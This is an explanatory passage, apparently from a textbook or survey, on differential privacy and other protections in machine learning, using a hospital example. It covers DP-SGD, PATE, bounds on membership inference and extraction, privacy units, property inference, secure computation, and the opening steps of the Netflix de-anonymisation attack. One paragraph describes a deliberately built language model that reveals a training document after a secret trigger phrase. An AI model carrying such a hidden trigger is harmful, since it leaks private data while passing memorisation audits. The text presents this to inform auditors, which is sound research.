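The hospitals could train normally and add noise to the final weights. Abadi and colleagues reject this for neural networks because nobody has a tight, usable description of how far one record can shift the weights, and enough noise for the worst case would ruin the model. Their method, DP-SGD, instead limits each record's influence at every step of stochastic gradient descent. With 10,000 records, one step might run as follows:

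1. **Sample.** The computer includes each record with probability q = 0.01, independently of the others, which selects about 100 records.
2. **Clip.** It computes a separate gradient for each selected record and shortens any gradient longer than a fixed length C. If C = 1 and Maria's gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5, it becomes (0.6, 0.8). A gradient of (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5 and stays as it is.
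3. **Add noise.** It adds up the clipped gradients and adds a random number to every entry of the sum, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σC.
4. **Update.** It divides the noisy sum by 100, multiplies it by the learning rate and moves the weights in the opposite direction.
5. **Account.** It records the privacy cost of the step.

After clipping, Maria's record can move the sum by at most 1. With σ = 4, the noise on each weight has a standard deviation of 4, which hides her contribution. The model can still learn a pattern that many patients share, because 100 gradients pointing the same way add up to a length of up to 100. Ordinary training sometimes clips gradients too, but usually after averaging them, which doesn't limit how much a single record contributes to the average. The noise and clipping reduce the model's accuracy.

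Sampling strengthens the guarantee because Maria's record plays no part in about 99 steps out of 100, and the adversary does not know which steps use it. Abadi and colleagues use the standard result that a step with guarantee (ε, δ) for the selected records has a guarantee of roughly (qε, qδ) for the whole dataset, provided ε is at most 1.

The proof assumes that the computer selects each record independently. Abadi and colleagues write that, for efficiency, programs in practice shuffle the records and cut them into groups of equal size, which differs slightly from what the proof describes. A newer compromise draws independent samples, then pads or trims each batch to a fixed size. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) used it to train a one-billion-weight language model at Google, and padding made up less than 2 per cent of their batches.

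### Adding up the cost of many steps

Training takes thousands of steps, and each one reveals a little more about the data. Basic composition, the addition applied to the 20 randomised answers, is always valid, and it sums δ as well as ε. But it is far too pessimistic for training, because it adds up the worst case for every step.

A closer analysis looks at the *privacy loss* of an outcome o:

c(o) = ln( Pr[M(D) = o] / Pr[M(D′) = o] )

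A positive loss means that the outcome points towards Maria's presence, and a negative loss means that it points towards her absence. Over many steps, gains and losses partly cancel, so the total grows more slowly than the number of steps. The *moments accountant* of Abadi and colleagues exploits this. For each step it bounds α(λ) = ln E[e^(λc)], a measure of how often large losses occur, for a range of values of λ. These bounds simply add up over the steps. At the end, the accountant converts their total into a guarantee with

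δ = min over λ of e^(α(λ) − λε)

The resulting ε grows in proportion to q√T, where T is the number of steps, so quadrupling the number of steps roughly doubles ε. For q = 0.01, σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps, Abadi and colleagues obtain ε ≈ 1.26. The best general composition theorem available at the time gave about 9.34 for the same training run, so the improvement comes entirely from a tighter proof. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, describes later accountants that refine the calculation further.

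The privacy accounting includes the loss from every training step, so the guarantee also holds against a partner hospital that sees each intermediate version of the model, as long as every update it receives already contains the noise.

VaultGemma shows how these quantities trade off at scale. It was trained for 100,000 steps, using about 518,000 text sequences per step on average. The noise multiplier σ was only 0.61, much lower than in the hospital example, yet the accountant gave ε ≤ 2 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Much of the difference comes from sampling a small fraction of the data at each step, roughly one sequence in 25,000 if the 13 trillion tokens (word fragments) of training text fill about 13 billion sequences.

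### Teachers that vote

*Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (Papernot, Abadi and colleagues, 2016) presents Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE), which leaves the training algorithm unchanged and instead adds noise to a vote among teacher models.

Suppose the hospitals divide their 10,000 patients into 100 separate groups and train one model, a "teacher", on each. They also have non-sensitive medical records without diagnoses. Every teacher votes "tuberculosis" or "no tuberculosis" on each of these records. The hospitals add random noise to both vote totals and publish only the label with the higher noisy total. They then train a "student" model on these newly labeled records, release it, and keep the teachers secret.

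Maria's record is in only one teacher's group, so it can change at most that teacher's vote, which lowers one total by one and raises the other by one. The noise comes from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/γ, and each published label then satisfies DP with ε = 2γ. With γ = 0.05, the typical noise is about 20 votes and ε is 0.1 for each label. The noise reverses the result about 3 per cent of the time if the teachers split 90 to 10 and about 38 per cent of the time if they split 55 to 45, so PATE works best where the teachers agree.

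Agreement among the teachers also reduces the privacy loss, since a single vote has little effect on the result when most teachers agree. In Papernot and colleagues' experiment on a benchmark of handwritten digits, the student needed 100 labels at γ = 0.05. Basic composition gives ε = 100 × 0.1 = 10. Their general formula for repeated votes gives 5.80, and an analysis that accounts for how strongly the teachers actually agreed gives 2.04, both with δ = 10⁻⁵.

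The student's privacy loss is fixed once it has its labels, so outside doctors can query it without limit, and the guarantee holds even if someone copies its weights. The method also works with any type of teacher, whereas DP-SGD needs a model trained by gradients. *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (2018) still requires public unlabelled data. The hospitals may find this hard to get, because their model is for people with HIV, few of whom would regard their blood counts as public.

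### The limit on membership inference

An adversary who wants to know whether Maria's record was in the training data studies the model and answers "yes" or "no". Let S be the set of models that lead to a "yes". If her record was in the data, a "yes" has probability Pr[M(D) ∈ S], which is the true-positive rate (TPR). If it was not, a "yes" has probability Pr[M(D′) ∈ S], the false-positive rate (FPR). The definition of DP then becomes a limit on the attack:

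TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

*That which we call private* (2019) starts from this inequality to bound attacks on trained models. At ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4, so if δ is negligible, an attacker who mistakes 1 per cent of non-members for members can correctly identify at most about 7.4 per cent of members. With 1,000 patients in the data and 1,000 outside it, the attacker would make ten mistakes and at most about 74 correct identifications.

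At ε = 8, e^ε is 2,981, and the same formula allows a true-positive rate of 2,981 per cent, which is no limit at all. Applying the definition to the "no" answers gives a companion inequality,

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ

which caps the true-positive rate at 99.97 per cent for the same attacker. The guarantee has some force left only against an attacker who makes almost no mistakes. At a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, for example, the limit at ε = 8 is 3 per cent.

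Adding the two inequalities yields the largest possible advantage. Write A for TPR − FPR, which equals the advantage 2p − 1 of the coin-flip game for membership inference. The sum is 1 + A ≤ e^ε(1 − A) + 2δ, and therefore

A ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1)

When δ = 0, the right-hand side equals the hyperbolic tangent tanh(ε/2). At ε = 2 the advantage cannot exceed 0.76, which corresponds to guessing correctly 88 per cent of the time. Both possible training sets in the coin-flip game have the same size, so ε has to be the one for replacing a record.

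*Bounding Membership Inference* (2022) traces how researchers arrived at this limit. An early bound on advantage, e^ε − 1, is 6.4 at ε = 2, although advantage cannot exceed 1. A later bound, 1 − e^−ε for δ = 0, gives 0.86 at the same ε. *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022) notes that an attacker can reach the current bound exactly in some cases, so no general proof can improve on it. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) plots the bound for each false-positive rate and concludes that advantage alone is not a reliable measure of leakage.

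In *A Critical Review on the Use (and Misuse) of Differential Privacy*, Blanco-Justicia, Sánchez and colleagues (2022) criticise machine-learning researchers who regard any ε below 10 as safe. They note that randomised response with ε = 8 reports a person's true answer 99.97 per cent of the time, which is almost no protection. They cite advice from Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of DP, to keep ε at or below 1.

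Their comparison is correct for the worst case, where the attacker knows everything except whether one record is present. Most real attackers know less. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) considers an attacker who knows a pool of 2n records and that a random half of them became the training set. It proves that some algorithms with no finite ε still limit this attacker to guessing membership correctly at most two-thirds of the time. This protection depends on the attacker's uncertainty about the other records, an assumption that DP was designed to avoid.

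### The limit on extraction

An attacker may also want the content of Maria's record, such as an identity number in her notes. How far DP prevents this depends on how easy the secret is to guess. In *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) model an attacker who knows the text before the secret, can query the model without limit, and then submits m guesses. Let κ be the attacker's best chance of including the secret in m guesses without the model, using everything else they know, including the rest of the training data.

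Their bound follows from the argument about membership. Imagine a test that answers "yes" whenever the attacker's list contains Maria's actual secret. If the model never trained on her record, it cannot raise the attacker's chances above κ, so the false-positive rate is at most κ. The true-positive rate is the attacker's rate of success when the model did train on her record. For δ = 0, the two inequalities therefore give

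success ≤ min(1, e^ε · κ, 1 − e^−ε(1 − κ))

The same training procedure, with the same ε, can protect one secret very well and another very little. Suppose ε = 2 and the attacker has one guess. If the secret is a random six-digit number, κ is one in a million and the model can raise the chance of success to at most about 7.4 in a million. If the secret is a yes-or-no diagnosis that the attacker would otherwise guess with a coin flip, κ is 50 per cent and the chance could rise to about 93 per cent.

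| ε | Members identifiable at a 1% false-positive rate | Largest membership advantage | Success for a one-in-a-million secret | Success for a 50–50 diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.05 | 1.1 in a million | 55% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.46 | 2.7 in a million | 82% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.76 | 7.4 in a million | 93% |
| 4 | 55% | 0.96 | 55 in a million | 99.1% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.999 | 0.3% | 99.98% |

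All the figures are upper limits for δ = 0. The general bound is e^ε · κ + δ, so δ can matter more than ε for rare secrets. At ε = 2, for example, a δ of 10⁻⁵ adds ten in a million to the bound of 7.4 in a million.

Che and colleagues also prove that the bound is tight for a wide range of baselines. They construct a procedure that publishes a list of m candidate secrets out of N, giving extra probability to lists that include the true one. The procedure satisfies DP and reaches the bound exactly for κ = m/N. With two candidates and one guess at ε = 2, it publishes Maria's true diagnosis 93 per cent of the time if her record is in the data, and picks one of the two at random if it is not. No proof could therefore guarantee her stronger protection at that ε without further facts about the training procedure.

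The hospitals can turn the result into a rule for choosing ε. The relevant measure of a secret is its min-entropy, H, the number of bits for which the likeliest value has probability 2^−H. To keep the risk of extraction below a level τ of at most one half, it is enough that

H ≥ ε · log₂ e + log₂(m/τ)

At ε = 2, a secret needs about 9.5 bits to keep the risk from one guess to 1 per cent. A random four-digit number has 13.3 bits, which is enough, while a yes-or-no answer has at most one. At ε = 8 the secret needs about 18.2 bits, and a random six-digit number still has enough.

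Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds*, reach a similar conclusion for neighbours that differ by a replacement. For δ = 0 and one target, their limit is e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/κ), which at ε = 2 gives 88 per cent for the yes-or-no diagnosis instead of 93. They then looked for an ε that would keep the attacker's advantage over guessing below 0.05 for the most exposed person, with δ = 10⁻⁵. For a random nine-digit number, an ε of 17.8 was enough. For people's names in a collection of company emails, ε had to be 2.37, because the surrounding text makes some names easy to guess. For nine-digit passwords, it had to be 0.25, since many people choose 123456789.

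These results qualify the criticism by Blanco-Justicia and colleagues. An ε of 8 does almost nothing to hide whether Maria took part or whether she has tuberculosis, but it can still protect a random identity number. Swanberg and colleagues themselves warn that practitioners might use such calculations to excuse weak privacy settings. The hospitals' records contain many yes-or-no facts, so the lenient figures do not apply to the information their patients are most likely to want hidden.

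The 2026 theorems also distinguish extraction from *counterfactual memorisation*, the difference that training on a record makes to the model's performance on it. For any score between 0 and 1, DP limits this difference to tanh(ε/2), the same value as the membership advantage. Che and colleagues prove that neither extraction nor counterfactual memorisation limits the other for the usual scores, which measure how well a model predicts a text word by word. They construct a model that reveals a document in full after a secret trigger phrase but predicts the document no better than if it had never trained on it. They also construct a model with measurable memorisation from which nobody can recover the document. Both are deliberate constructions, and building the first requires control of the training run. These results matter mainly to auditors, who might otherwise take a low memorisation score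 as proof that a model cannot repeat its data.

### One record, one sequence or one person

A DP guarantee protects the *privacy unit*, which is whatever the definition adds, removes or replaces. So far the unit has been one record. If Maria visited the hospitals ten times and each visit produced a record, the guarantee covers each visit separately.

Applying the definition repeatedly gives a guarantee for all ten visits. Removing one visit changes any probability by a factor of at most e^ε, and each further removal multiplies that bound by e^ε, so the factor for k visits is at most e^(kε). This is called *group privacy*. A guarantee of ε = 0.5 per record becomes ε = 5 for Maria as a person. If δ is above zero, δ also grows with the number of visits.

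Che and colleagues found that when a dataset contains k copies of one record, converting ε to kε somewhat overstates the possible privacy loss. For two copies at ε = 1, the largest possible memorisation advantage is 0.63, whereas the conversion gives 0.76. For ten copies the exact figure is above 0.99, so the exact calculation helps little when a record is repeated many times.

The hospitals could choose the patient as the unit instead. In each training step they would sample patients, sum each patient's gradients and clip the sum to length C. The guarantee would then hold for Maria's whole contribution, however often she visited, but clipping would discard more of the information from patients with many records. The unit can also be smaller than a person's record. The NIST glossary's entry for *event-level privacy* describes neighbouring databases that differ in one event, such as a single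 transaction.

The privacy unit is harder to choose for text, and *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists this choice among the difficulties of generating private text. VaultGemma's unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. The developers cut long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together, so a unit does not correspond to a document or a person. A medical file of 5,000 tokens would span at least five sequences, and with five the general rule would give it ε = 10 instead of 2.

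Repetition weakens the guarantee in the same way. The developers drew some documents up to seven times and counted the resulting sequences as separate units. Under the general rule, the guarantee for seven copies of one sequence is ε = 14. Since e^14 is about 1.2 million, the guarantee no longer limits the chance of extracting a one-in-a-million secret from such a sequence. VaultGemma's ε of 2 therefore cannot rule out that the model reveals repeated text, though this does not show that it does.

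Even a patient-level guarantee covers only the patient's own files. If the notes on Maria's brother mention her tuberculosis, deleting her file leaves that fact in the training data. Swanberg and colleagues warn that the standard guarantee fails when records depend on each other like this. In the bound by Che and colleagues, the notes on her brother are part of the attacker's prior knowledge, which pushes κ towards 1 and leaves Maria with almost no protection.

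The guarantee also covers only the data that went through the private procedure. If the hospitals use DP-SGD to adapt a public language model to their patients' notes, the guarantee covers those notes but not the model's original training text. Sinha and colleagues point out that the public model may already have memorised personal details from that text, and that later private training does not erase them. The final model is therefore private for the hospitals' patients but may not be for people whose details appear in the original text.

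### Facts about the whole training set

The guarantee largely does not cover property inference. Suppose an outsider wants to know whether 10 or 20 per cent of the hospitals' 10,000 patients carry drug-resistant tuberculosis. The two possible training sets differ in 1,000 records. With ε = 1 per record, group privacy allows the probability of any outcome to change by a factor of up to e^1000, which is effectively no restriction.

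The hospitals could try to protect groups of 1,000 by setting ε to 0.001 per record, but the noise this requires would leave little to learn. *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms* (2022) concludes that group privacy is generally useful only for groups that are small relative to the dataset. It proposes using a separate definition, distribution privacy, which treats the overall make-up of the data as the secret.

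*Leakage of Dataset Properties in Multi-Party Machine Learning* (2020) observes that part of the difficulty is that a useful differentially private algorithm is supposed to learn facts about the population while protecting individuals. The paper also finds that deleting the sensitive column doesn't prevent the leakage, because other columns are correlated with it. When more than two parties train together and the attacker controls only one, the paper observes, the attacker has more trouble telling whose data has the property. For example, a curious hospital might learn that drug resistance is common among its partners' patients without learning which partner treats the resistant patients.

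Language models can also reveal properties of their training data as a whole, a risk that *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025) distinguishes from the individual-level breaches that DP addresses. One attack in the paper estimates a property from how often the model uses certain words. Earlier defences changed the mix of the training data, which requires access to the data and a new training run. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, instead train the finished model further until the property appears in its outputs at a ratio the defender has chosen. Their evidence is experimental, so hospitals that adopted the method would know only how it performed against known attacks, whereas DP's protection of individual patients is proven against any attack.

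### Conclusions that hold for everyone

DP also does not prevent disclosures that follow from what a model learns about people in general, which De Cristofaro regards as unavoidable. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati et al., 2016) gives the example of a model that uncovers a strong correlation between visible traits and a genetic predisposition to a disease. Anyone can then infer something about a person's genome from seeing them, and the model's creator could not have prevented this by choosing a different sample.

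Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, defend the exclusion with the example of a smoker whose insurance premium rises after a medical study shows that smoking causes cancer. In their view, the study has not leaked the smoker's information, because the premium would have risen by the same amount if the smoker had not taken part. The smoker may also benefit from the study, for instance by deciding to quit.

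The same reasoning applies to Maria's diagnosis. Suppose a model trained without her record can diagnose tuberculosis from blood counts with 95 per cent accuracy. An employer with her blood counts from a staff health check could then use the model to diagnose her with that accuracy. DP limits only how much her own record adds to what the employer can infer. A smaller ε would hide her diagnosis from the employer only if the extra noise made the model worse at diagnosing everyone.

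## Whether one promise implies the other

Protecting the data sometimes protects the model too. Anonymisation and noise alter the data, so whatever protection they provide carries over to any model trained on the altered data. Encryption and trusted hardware change only who can read the data, so training under them yields the same model as ordinary training apart from rounding, and that model leaks the same information. Conversely, even a well-protected model does not hide the records from the party that trained it.

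### From protected data to a protected model

Suppose every patient randomises their record before handing it over, and the hospitals train only on the resulting noisy table. The trained model can then depend on Maria's record only through her noisy row. Dwork and Roth prove the general result, known as *post-processing*. If a procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy (DP), and f is any procedure that works on M's output without consulting the original data, then running M followed by f also satisfies DP with the same ε and δ.

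The proof is short. Here M produces the noisy table, f is the training and S is any set of models. Let T be the set of noisy tables from which f produces a model in S. Then

Pr[f(M(D)) ∈ S] = Pr[M(D) ∈ T]

≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ T] + δ

= e^ε · Pr[f(M(D′)) ∈ S] + δ

The middle step applies the definition of DP to the set T. Training usually also involves random choices, such as the starting weights. If the hospitals fixed those choices in advance, f would be a deterministic function and the proof would apply directly. Averaging over all possible choices preserves the bound.

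The coin-flipping scheme for drug use has an ε of ln 3. An outside doctor who would otherwise give even odds that Maria has used drugs can therefore become at most 75 per cent certain, however many queries the doctor sends. Someone who steals the weights can do no better. Dwork and Roth explain informally that an analyst cannot increase the privacy loss "simply by sitting in a corner and thinking" about the output.

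The condition on f is easy to break by accident. If the hospitals train 20 models on the noisy table and publish the one that scores best on the true records, the theorem no longer covers the published model, because the choice depended on the true records. The guarantee also weakens if patients randomise only their answer about drug use and report exact blood counts, because the blood counts may reveal the drug use.

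The theorem also applies after training. The hospitals can compress a model trained with DP, publish its answers or train it further on other people's records, and the guarantee for the original patients stays the same.

Similar reasoning applies to an anonymised table, although it has no ε for the model to inherit. Anyone who holds the table could train the model from it, so they can learn nothing from the model that they could not learn from the table. The table's weaknesses carry over too. In the 4-anonymous table for the cloud operator, all four patients aged 30–39 in postcode area 130** had tuberculosis. A model trained on that table may learn to answer "tuberculosis" for everyone in the group, including the employee's neighbour. The hospital might have shown the table only to the operator, under contract, whereas the model gives the same answer to every doctor who uses it.

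### Correct encryption, revealing results

Ten employees want to know their firm's total pay without disclosing their salaries, so they compute it by secure multi-party computation (MPC) and get 512,000. After one of them leaves, the other nine repeat the computation and get 463,000. Anyone who sees both totals can work out that the departed colleague earned 49,000, provided nobody else's pay changed. Both computations were correct, and neither disclosed anything beyond its output.

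Dwork and Roth describe a differencing attack in which an analyst asks how many people in a medical database have the sickle cell trait, and then how many people not named X have it. The difference between the two answers reveals whether X has the trait. The data holder could try to refuse such pairs of questions, but Dwork and Roth point out that a refusal can itself reveal something. Recognising every dangerous combination may also be computationally infeasible.

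Baccarini, Blanton and Zou (2022), in *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output*, measured how much a securely computed average reveals about one person's salary. They modelled the computation on a series of studies of the gender pay gap in Boston, whose designers recommended at least five contributors. With salaries distributed as in real data, one average removed less than 5 per cent of an attacker's uncertainty about the target if the attacker did not control at least five of the other participants. Reducing the loss to 1 per cent required 24 such participants. When the group ran the computation again, protection was best if half of the participants were new. The payroll example is far from this ideal because only one person changed.

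Adding noise to the totals would stop the subtraction from revealing a salary, but the noise needed is too large for a group of ten. Suppose the firm caps salaries at 100,000 and wants ε = 1 for each total. One person can then change the total by up to 100,000, so the noise has a standard deviation of about 141,000, more than a quarter of the payroll. In a firm with 10,000 staff and a payroll of 500 million, the same standard deviation would be about 0.03 per cent of the payroll.

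Stronger encryption could not remove the problem. Dwork and Roth sketch a proof that a procedure without randomness cannot offer any worthwhile guarantee against an adversary with arbitrary outside knowledge. If such a procedure is useful, it gives different results for some pair of datasets. If one of these datasets is changed into the other one row at a time, the result must change at some step. An adversary who knows that the real data are one of the two datasets on either side of that step can work out the unknown row from the result. Ordinary training involves some randomness, but nobody has calibrated it to the influence of a single record, so it comes with no bound on privacy loss.

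Some models leak their training data directly. A *nearest-neighbour* model stores all its training records and predicts a new patient's diagnosis by returning the diagnosis of the most similar stored patient. If the three hospitals train such a model by MPC and each receives a copy, each also receives the other hospitals' patient records. The protocol still meets its security definition, because an honest outsider would have given them the same model.

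A nearest-neighbour model can still reveal patients' data even if it stays encrypted on the servers and users can only query it. An employer who types in Maria's exact age, postcode and blood counts gets the diagnosis of the closest stored patient, who is Maria. Neural networks don't store a list of records, so experiments are needed to measure how much they reveal.

### How much a total hides

Secure aggregation shows the server only the sum of the hospitals' updates, so the other updates might act as noise that hides any single one. *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks* (Ngo, Östman and colleagues, 2024) tests this by treating the sum as a local DP mechanism. In this test, a curious server has two candidate updates for one participant and must decide which of them went into the sum.

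An update is hard to defend because it has many entries. Suppose the two candidates differ by 0.5 in every entry, and the sum of everyone else's updates varies with a standard deviation of 10. In a single entry the gap is only 0.05 standard deviations, so a server using that entry alone would guess wrong about 49 per cent of the time. If the entries vary independently, the gap, measured in standard deviations, grows with the square root of the number of entries. With 10,000 entries it reaches 5 standard deviations, and the server guesses wrong about 0.6 per cent of the time.

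The entries of a real update are correlated, so the attack estimates how they vary together. When Ngo and colleagues tried it on models trained on census records and handwritten digits, the server could keep both kinds of error low at once after a single round of training. They assume that the participants' updates are independent, which is the most favourable case for privacy. But they also give the server good candidates to choose between and knowledge of how the other updates are distributed, which a real operator may lack. They recommend adding noise as well.

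A server can also look for facts about one participant. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) describes attacks that do this by combining evidence from the totals of several rounds. The published result carries a separate risk. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026), in which several institutions jointly analyze blood donors' cells, measures this risk with a simple attack. Donors whose data shaped the result tend to fit it better than outsiders do, so an attacker can use the quality of the fit to guess who took part.

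### From a protected model back to the data

The reverse implication fails because the definition of central DP restricts only the probabilities of what a procedure publishes, not what the people running it can see. Suppose the cloud operator trains a model by DP-SGD, publishes it and keeps a copy of every patient's file. The published model has the same distribution as if the operator had deleted the files, so the guarantee still holds. The guarantee also does not cover the queries that outside doctors send.

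Dwork and Roth point out that the trusted party may destroy the original data after publishing a final result, which at least shortens the period of exposure. If a cryptographic protocol adds the noise instead, nobody sees the exact data. Capano and colleagues describe this as a way of keeping both promises with the accuracy of central noise.

### Where the noise goes and what it costs

DP can provide either guarantee because it is a property of a procedure, and the procedure can be one patient's coin flips or an entire training run. The noise protects patients from anyone who sees only data or results produced after it is added. If patients add it themselves, it protects them from the hospital, the operator and everyone who uses the model. If the operator adds it to the gradients, it protects patients from the other hospitals and the outside doctors but not from the operator.

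Xu and colleagues accordingly list DP under both the data-oriented and the model-oriented guarantee. In one place, however, their survey includes DP-SGD among the methods for preparing data, which is misleading because DP-SGD does not hide the data from the trainer.

Capano and colleagues list several places to add noise. Noise in the input can hide the patterns that the model should learn. Noise in the loss function requires a strongly convex loss (one that curves upwards everywhere, like a bowl), which neural networks usually don't have. They conclude that the most practical place is the gradients, where DP-SGD adds its noise.

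Adding noise early reduces accuracy. Suppose 10,000 patients answer the question about drug use by randomised response with ε = ln 3. Each answer has a variance of 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16, whether the true answer is yes or no, so the number of "yes" answers has a variance of 1,875 and a standard deviation of about 43. The hospitals have to double the number of "yes" answers to estimate the true count, which also doubles the standard deviation, to about 87.

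With central noise, one patient can change the true count by at most one, so a single random number from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε = 0.91 is enough, and its standard deviation is about 1.3. In general, for n people,

local error = √n · e^(ε/2) / (e^ε − 1)

central error = √2 / ε

If 1,000 of the patients have used drugs, the local error is about 9 per cent of the true count and the central error about 0.1 per cent. Randomised response would need an ε of about 8.7 to match the central error. Each patient would then have about a 1 in 6,000 chance of giving a false answer, which provides almost no protection.

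The gap in error between central and local noise widens as the population grows. Dwork and Roth consider counting how many of the more than 300 million people in the US census have each of 10,000 first names. With central noise at ε = 1, there is a 95 per cent chance that all 10,000 counts are within about 12 of their true values. With local noise at the same ε, even a single yes-or-no count over 300 million people would have an error of about 17,000.

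In an intermediate arrangement, each of the three hospitals could count its own patients' true answers, add central noise and send only the noisy count to the operator. The error of the combined count would be √3 × 1.3, or about 2.2. Patients would have to trust their own hospital, which already knows their history, but not the operator or the other two hospitals. For counts, this is nearly as accurate as adding noise centrally and requires nearly as little trust as having patients randomize their own answers. The loss of accuracy for a full model is harder to predict because each hospital adds noise in every round of training.

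### Facts that escape both promises

Property inference can succeed even when both promises hold for every individual. Suppose the 10,000 patients use the same randomised response to report whether their infection resists drugs. Each patient has a guarantee of ε = ln 3 against everyone, including the operator, and by post-processing the guarantee extends to any model trained on the answers. But randomised response is designed to estimate population shares, so the operator can easily tell whether 10 or 20 per cent of infections are resistant. The difference is 1,000 patients, more than 11 times the standard error of 87.

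Encryption does not prevent this either. *Leakage of Dataset Properties in Multi-Party Machine Learning* assumes perfect multi-party computation and lets a curious partner only query the joint model. In experiments on tables, texts and networks, the partner had to guess which of two values of a sensitive attribute was more common in the other party's data. When the attribute was left out of the training data, the partner guessed correctly between 59 and 96 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. A party that joins an existing group is more exposed than the existing members, because they can compare the model before and after it joined. In tests with an artificial attribute, the attack did little better than chance when the attribute was unrelated to what the model predicted.

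Whether this breaks the promise depends on its wording. Xu and colleagues include properties among the private information that a model-oriented guarantee should protect, but DP, the main method for providing that guarantee, protects individuals and leaves facts about large groups exposed. Dwork and Roth consider the weaker protection for large groups desirable. If a survey replaced all its cancer patients with healthy teenagers, for example, the share who regularly run three miles should change. This reasoning does not help the hospitals, whose rate of drug resistance could stigmatise a district.

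### Grading the whole pipeline

Since neither promise implies the other in general, Xu and colleagues propose grading the entire route from data to predictions. They ask which parties the data owner trusts at each boundary and distinguish six grades:

| Grade | Requirement | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| None | No protection; raw data go to outside parties | Upload readable records and publish the model |
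| Global | A trusted party trains on raw data, and the model limits leakage | DP-SGD on the hospitals' own computers |
| Vanilla local | No direct sharing of raw data | Anonymised tables, noisy records or plain federated learning |
| Primary local | As above, and honest but curious outsiders cannot read the updates | Secure aggregation |
| Enhanced local | As above, with outsiders whom nobody trusts at all | Secure aggregation that withstands a malicious server |
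| Full | Local and global protection together | Secure aggregation with DP |

The scheme improves on judging the data and the model separately because it requires the hospitals to state whom they trust. It also shows that full protection requires both encrypted training and a private model.

The grades can't be ranked from weakest to strongest. "Enhanced local" offers no protection against an outside doctor, even though it sounds stronger than "global", and "global" offers none against a dishonest operator. The scheme therefore still distinguishes data from model, and adds degrees of distrust on the data side.

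Systems with the same grade can also differ greatly. Plain federated learning and randomised response both count as vanilla local, but only randomised response limits what the server can infer and, by post-processing, what the model reveals. The grades are qualitative, so a model with ε = 0.1 ranks no higher than one with ε = 8. Ngo and colleagues' attack also casts doubt on "primary local", since a curious server may be able to distinguish updates that count as protected under that grade.

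The scheme is designed from the point of view of whoever supplies the training data, so the grades do not show whether the operator can read an outside doctor's queries. They also do not show whether the operator did what it promised. A hospital cannot tell from a finished model whether the operator added the noise. Usynin and colleagues therefore list verification of the result as a separate requirement, which trusted hardware or cryptographic proofs could meet. Xu and colleagues concede that a grade depends heavily on the threat model, so the hospitals learn little from a high grade until they ask what each adversary can still learn.

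### Which method stops whom

Another kind of defence changes only the answers a service returns. *Purifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) filters the model's output so that its probabilities for training records look like those for other records, and it deliberately changes some predicted labels. In the paper's tests, the accuracy of one membership attack fell from 70.36 to 51.71 per cent, close to blind guessing. There is no proof that other attacks would fail. The filter also stores the model's predictions for the training records whose labels it changes. Someone who obtained both the weights and this store could run a suspected record through the model and check whether the store contains a matching prediction.

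Except for the row on encrypted queries, the table below compares how well the methods protect individual training records. The entries apply when every method works as designed, the servers do not collude and the other hospital receives the finished model. "Up to ε" means that the DP bound for the chosen ε and δ limits the adversary.

| Method | Cloud operator | Another hospital | Outside doctor | Holder of the weights |
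|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymised table | Sees the blurred table | Learns no more than the table reveals | Learns no more than the table reveals | Learns no more than the table reveals |
| Noise added by each patient | Up to ε | Up to ε | Up to ε | Up to ε |
| Plain federated learning | No records, but readable updates | No records, but every version of the model | No protection | No protection |
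| Federated learning with secure aggregation | Sees only totals | No records, but every version of the model | No protection | No protection |
| Training by MPC or homomorphic encryption | Protected | No records, but the exact model | No protection | No protection |
| Training in trusted hardware | Protected if the chip is sound | No records, but the exact model | No protection | No protection |
| Central DP with a trusted operator | No protection | Up to ε | Up to ε | Up to ε |
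| Filtered or limited answers | No protection | No protection | Some protection, without proof | No protection |
| Encrypted queries | Cannot read queries; training records need a separate method | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| Encrypted training with central DP | Protected | Up to ε | Up to ε | Up to ε |

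## Experiments that try to recover people from protected data

Many datasets are called anonymous without proof, including film ratings without names, redacted interviews and the updates that hospitals send in federated learning. The evidence about their anonymity comes from researchers who attack the data as an adversary would. A successful attack refutes the claim that the data are anonymous, but a failed one shows only that one method did not work with the information its designers had, and a later method may succeed.

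### Film ratings without names

In October 2006 the film-rental company Netflix published about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. It removed everything about the subscribers except their ratings and the dates. Netflix said that even people who knew all their own ratings probably could not reliably find their own records, because it had released only a sample and had altered some of the data.

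Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, tested this claim. A rating is not a quasi-identifier in the usual sense, since hundreds of subscribers share almost any single one. Netflix also could not know in advance which films an attacker would know about. The attack therefore uses whatever the attacker has:

1. Compare the few films the attacker knows about with every record in the file, allowing for errors in ratings and dates.
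2. Add up the agreements, giving each film a weight of 1/log n, where n is the number of subscribers who rated it. A rare film counts for more than a blockbuster.
3. Accept the best record only if its score beats the second-best by more than 1.5 standard deviations of all the scores. Otherwise report no match.

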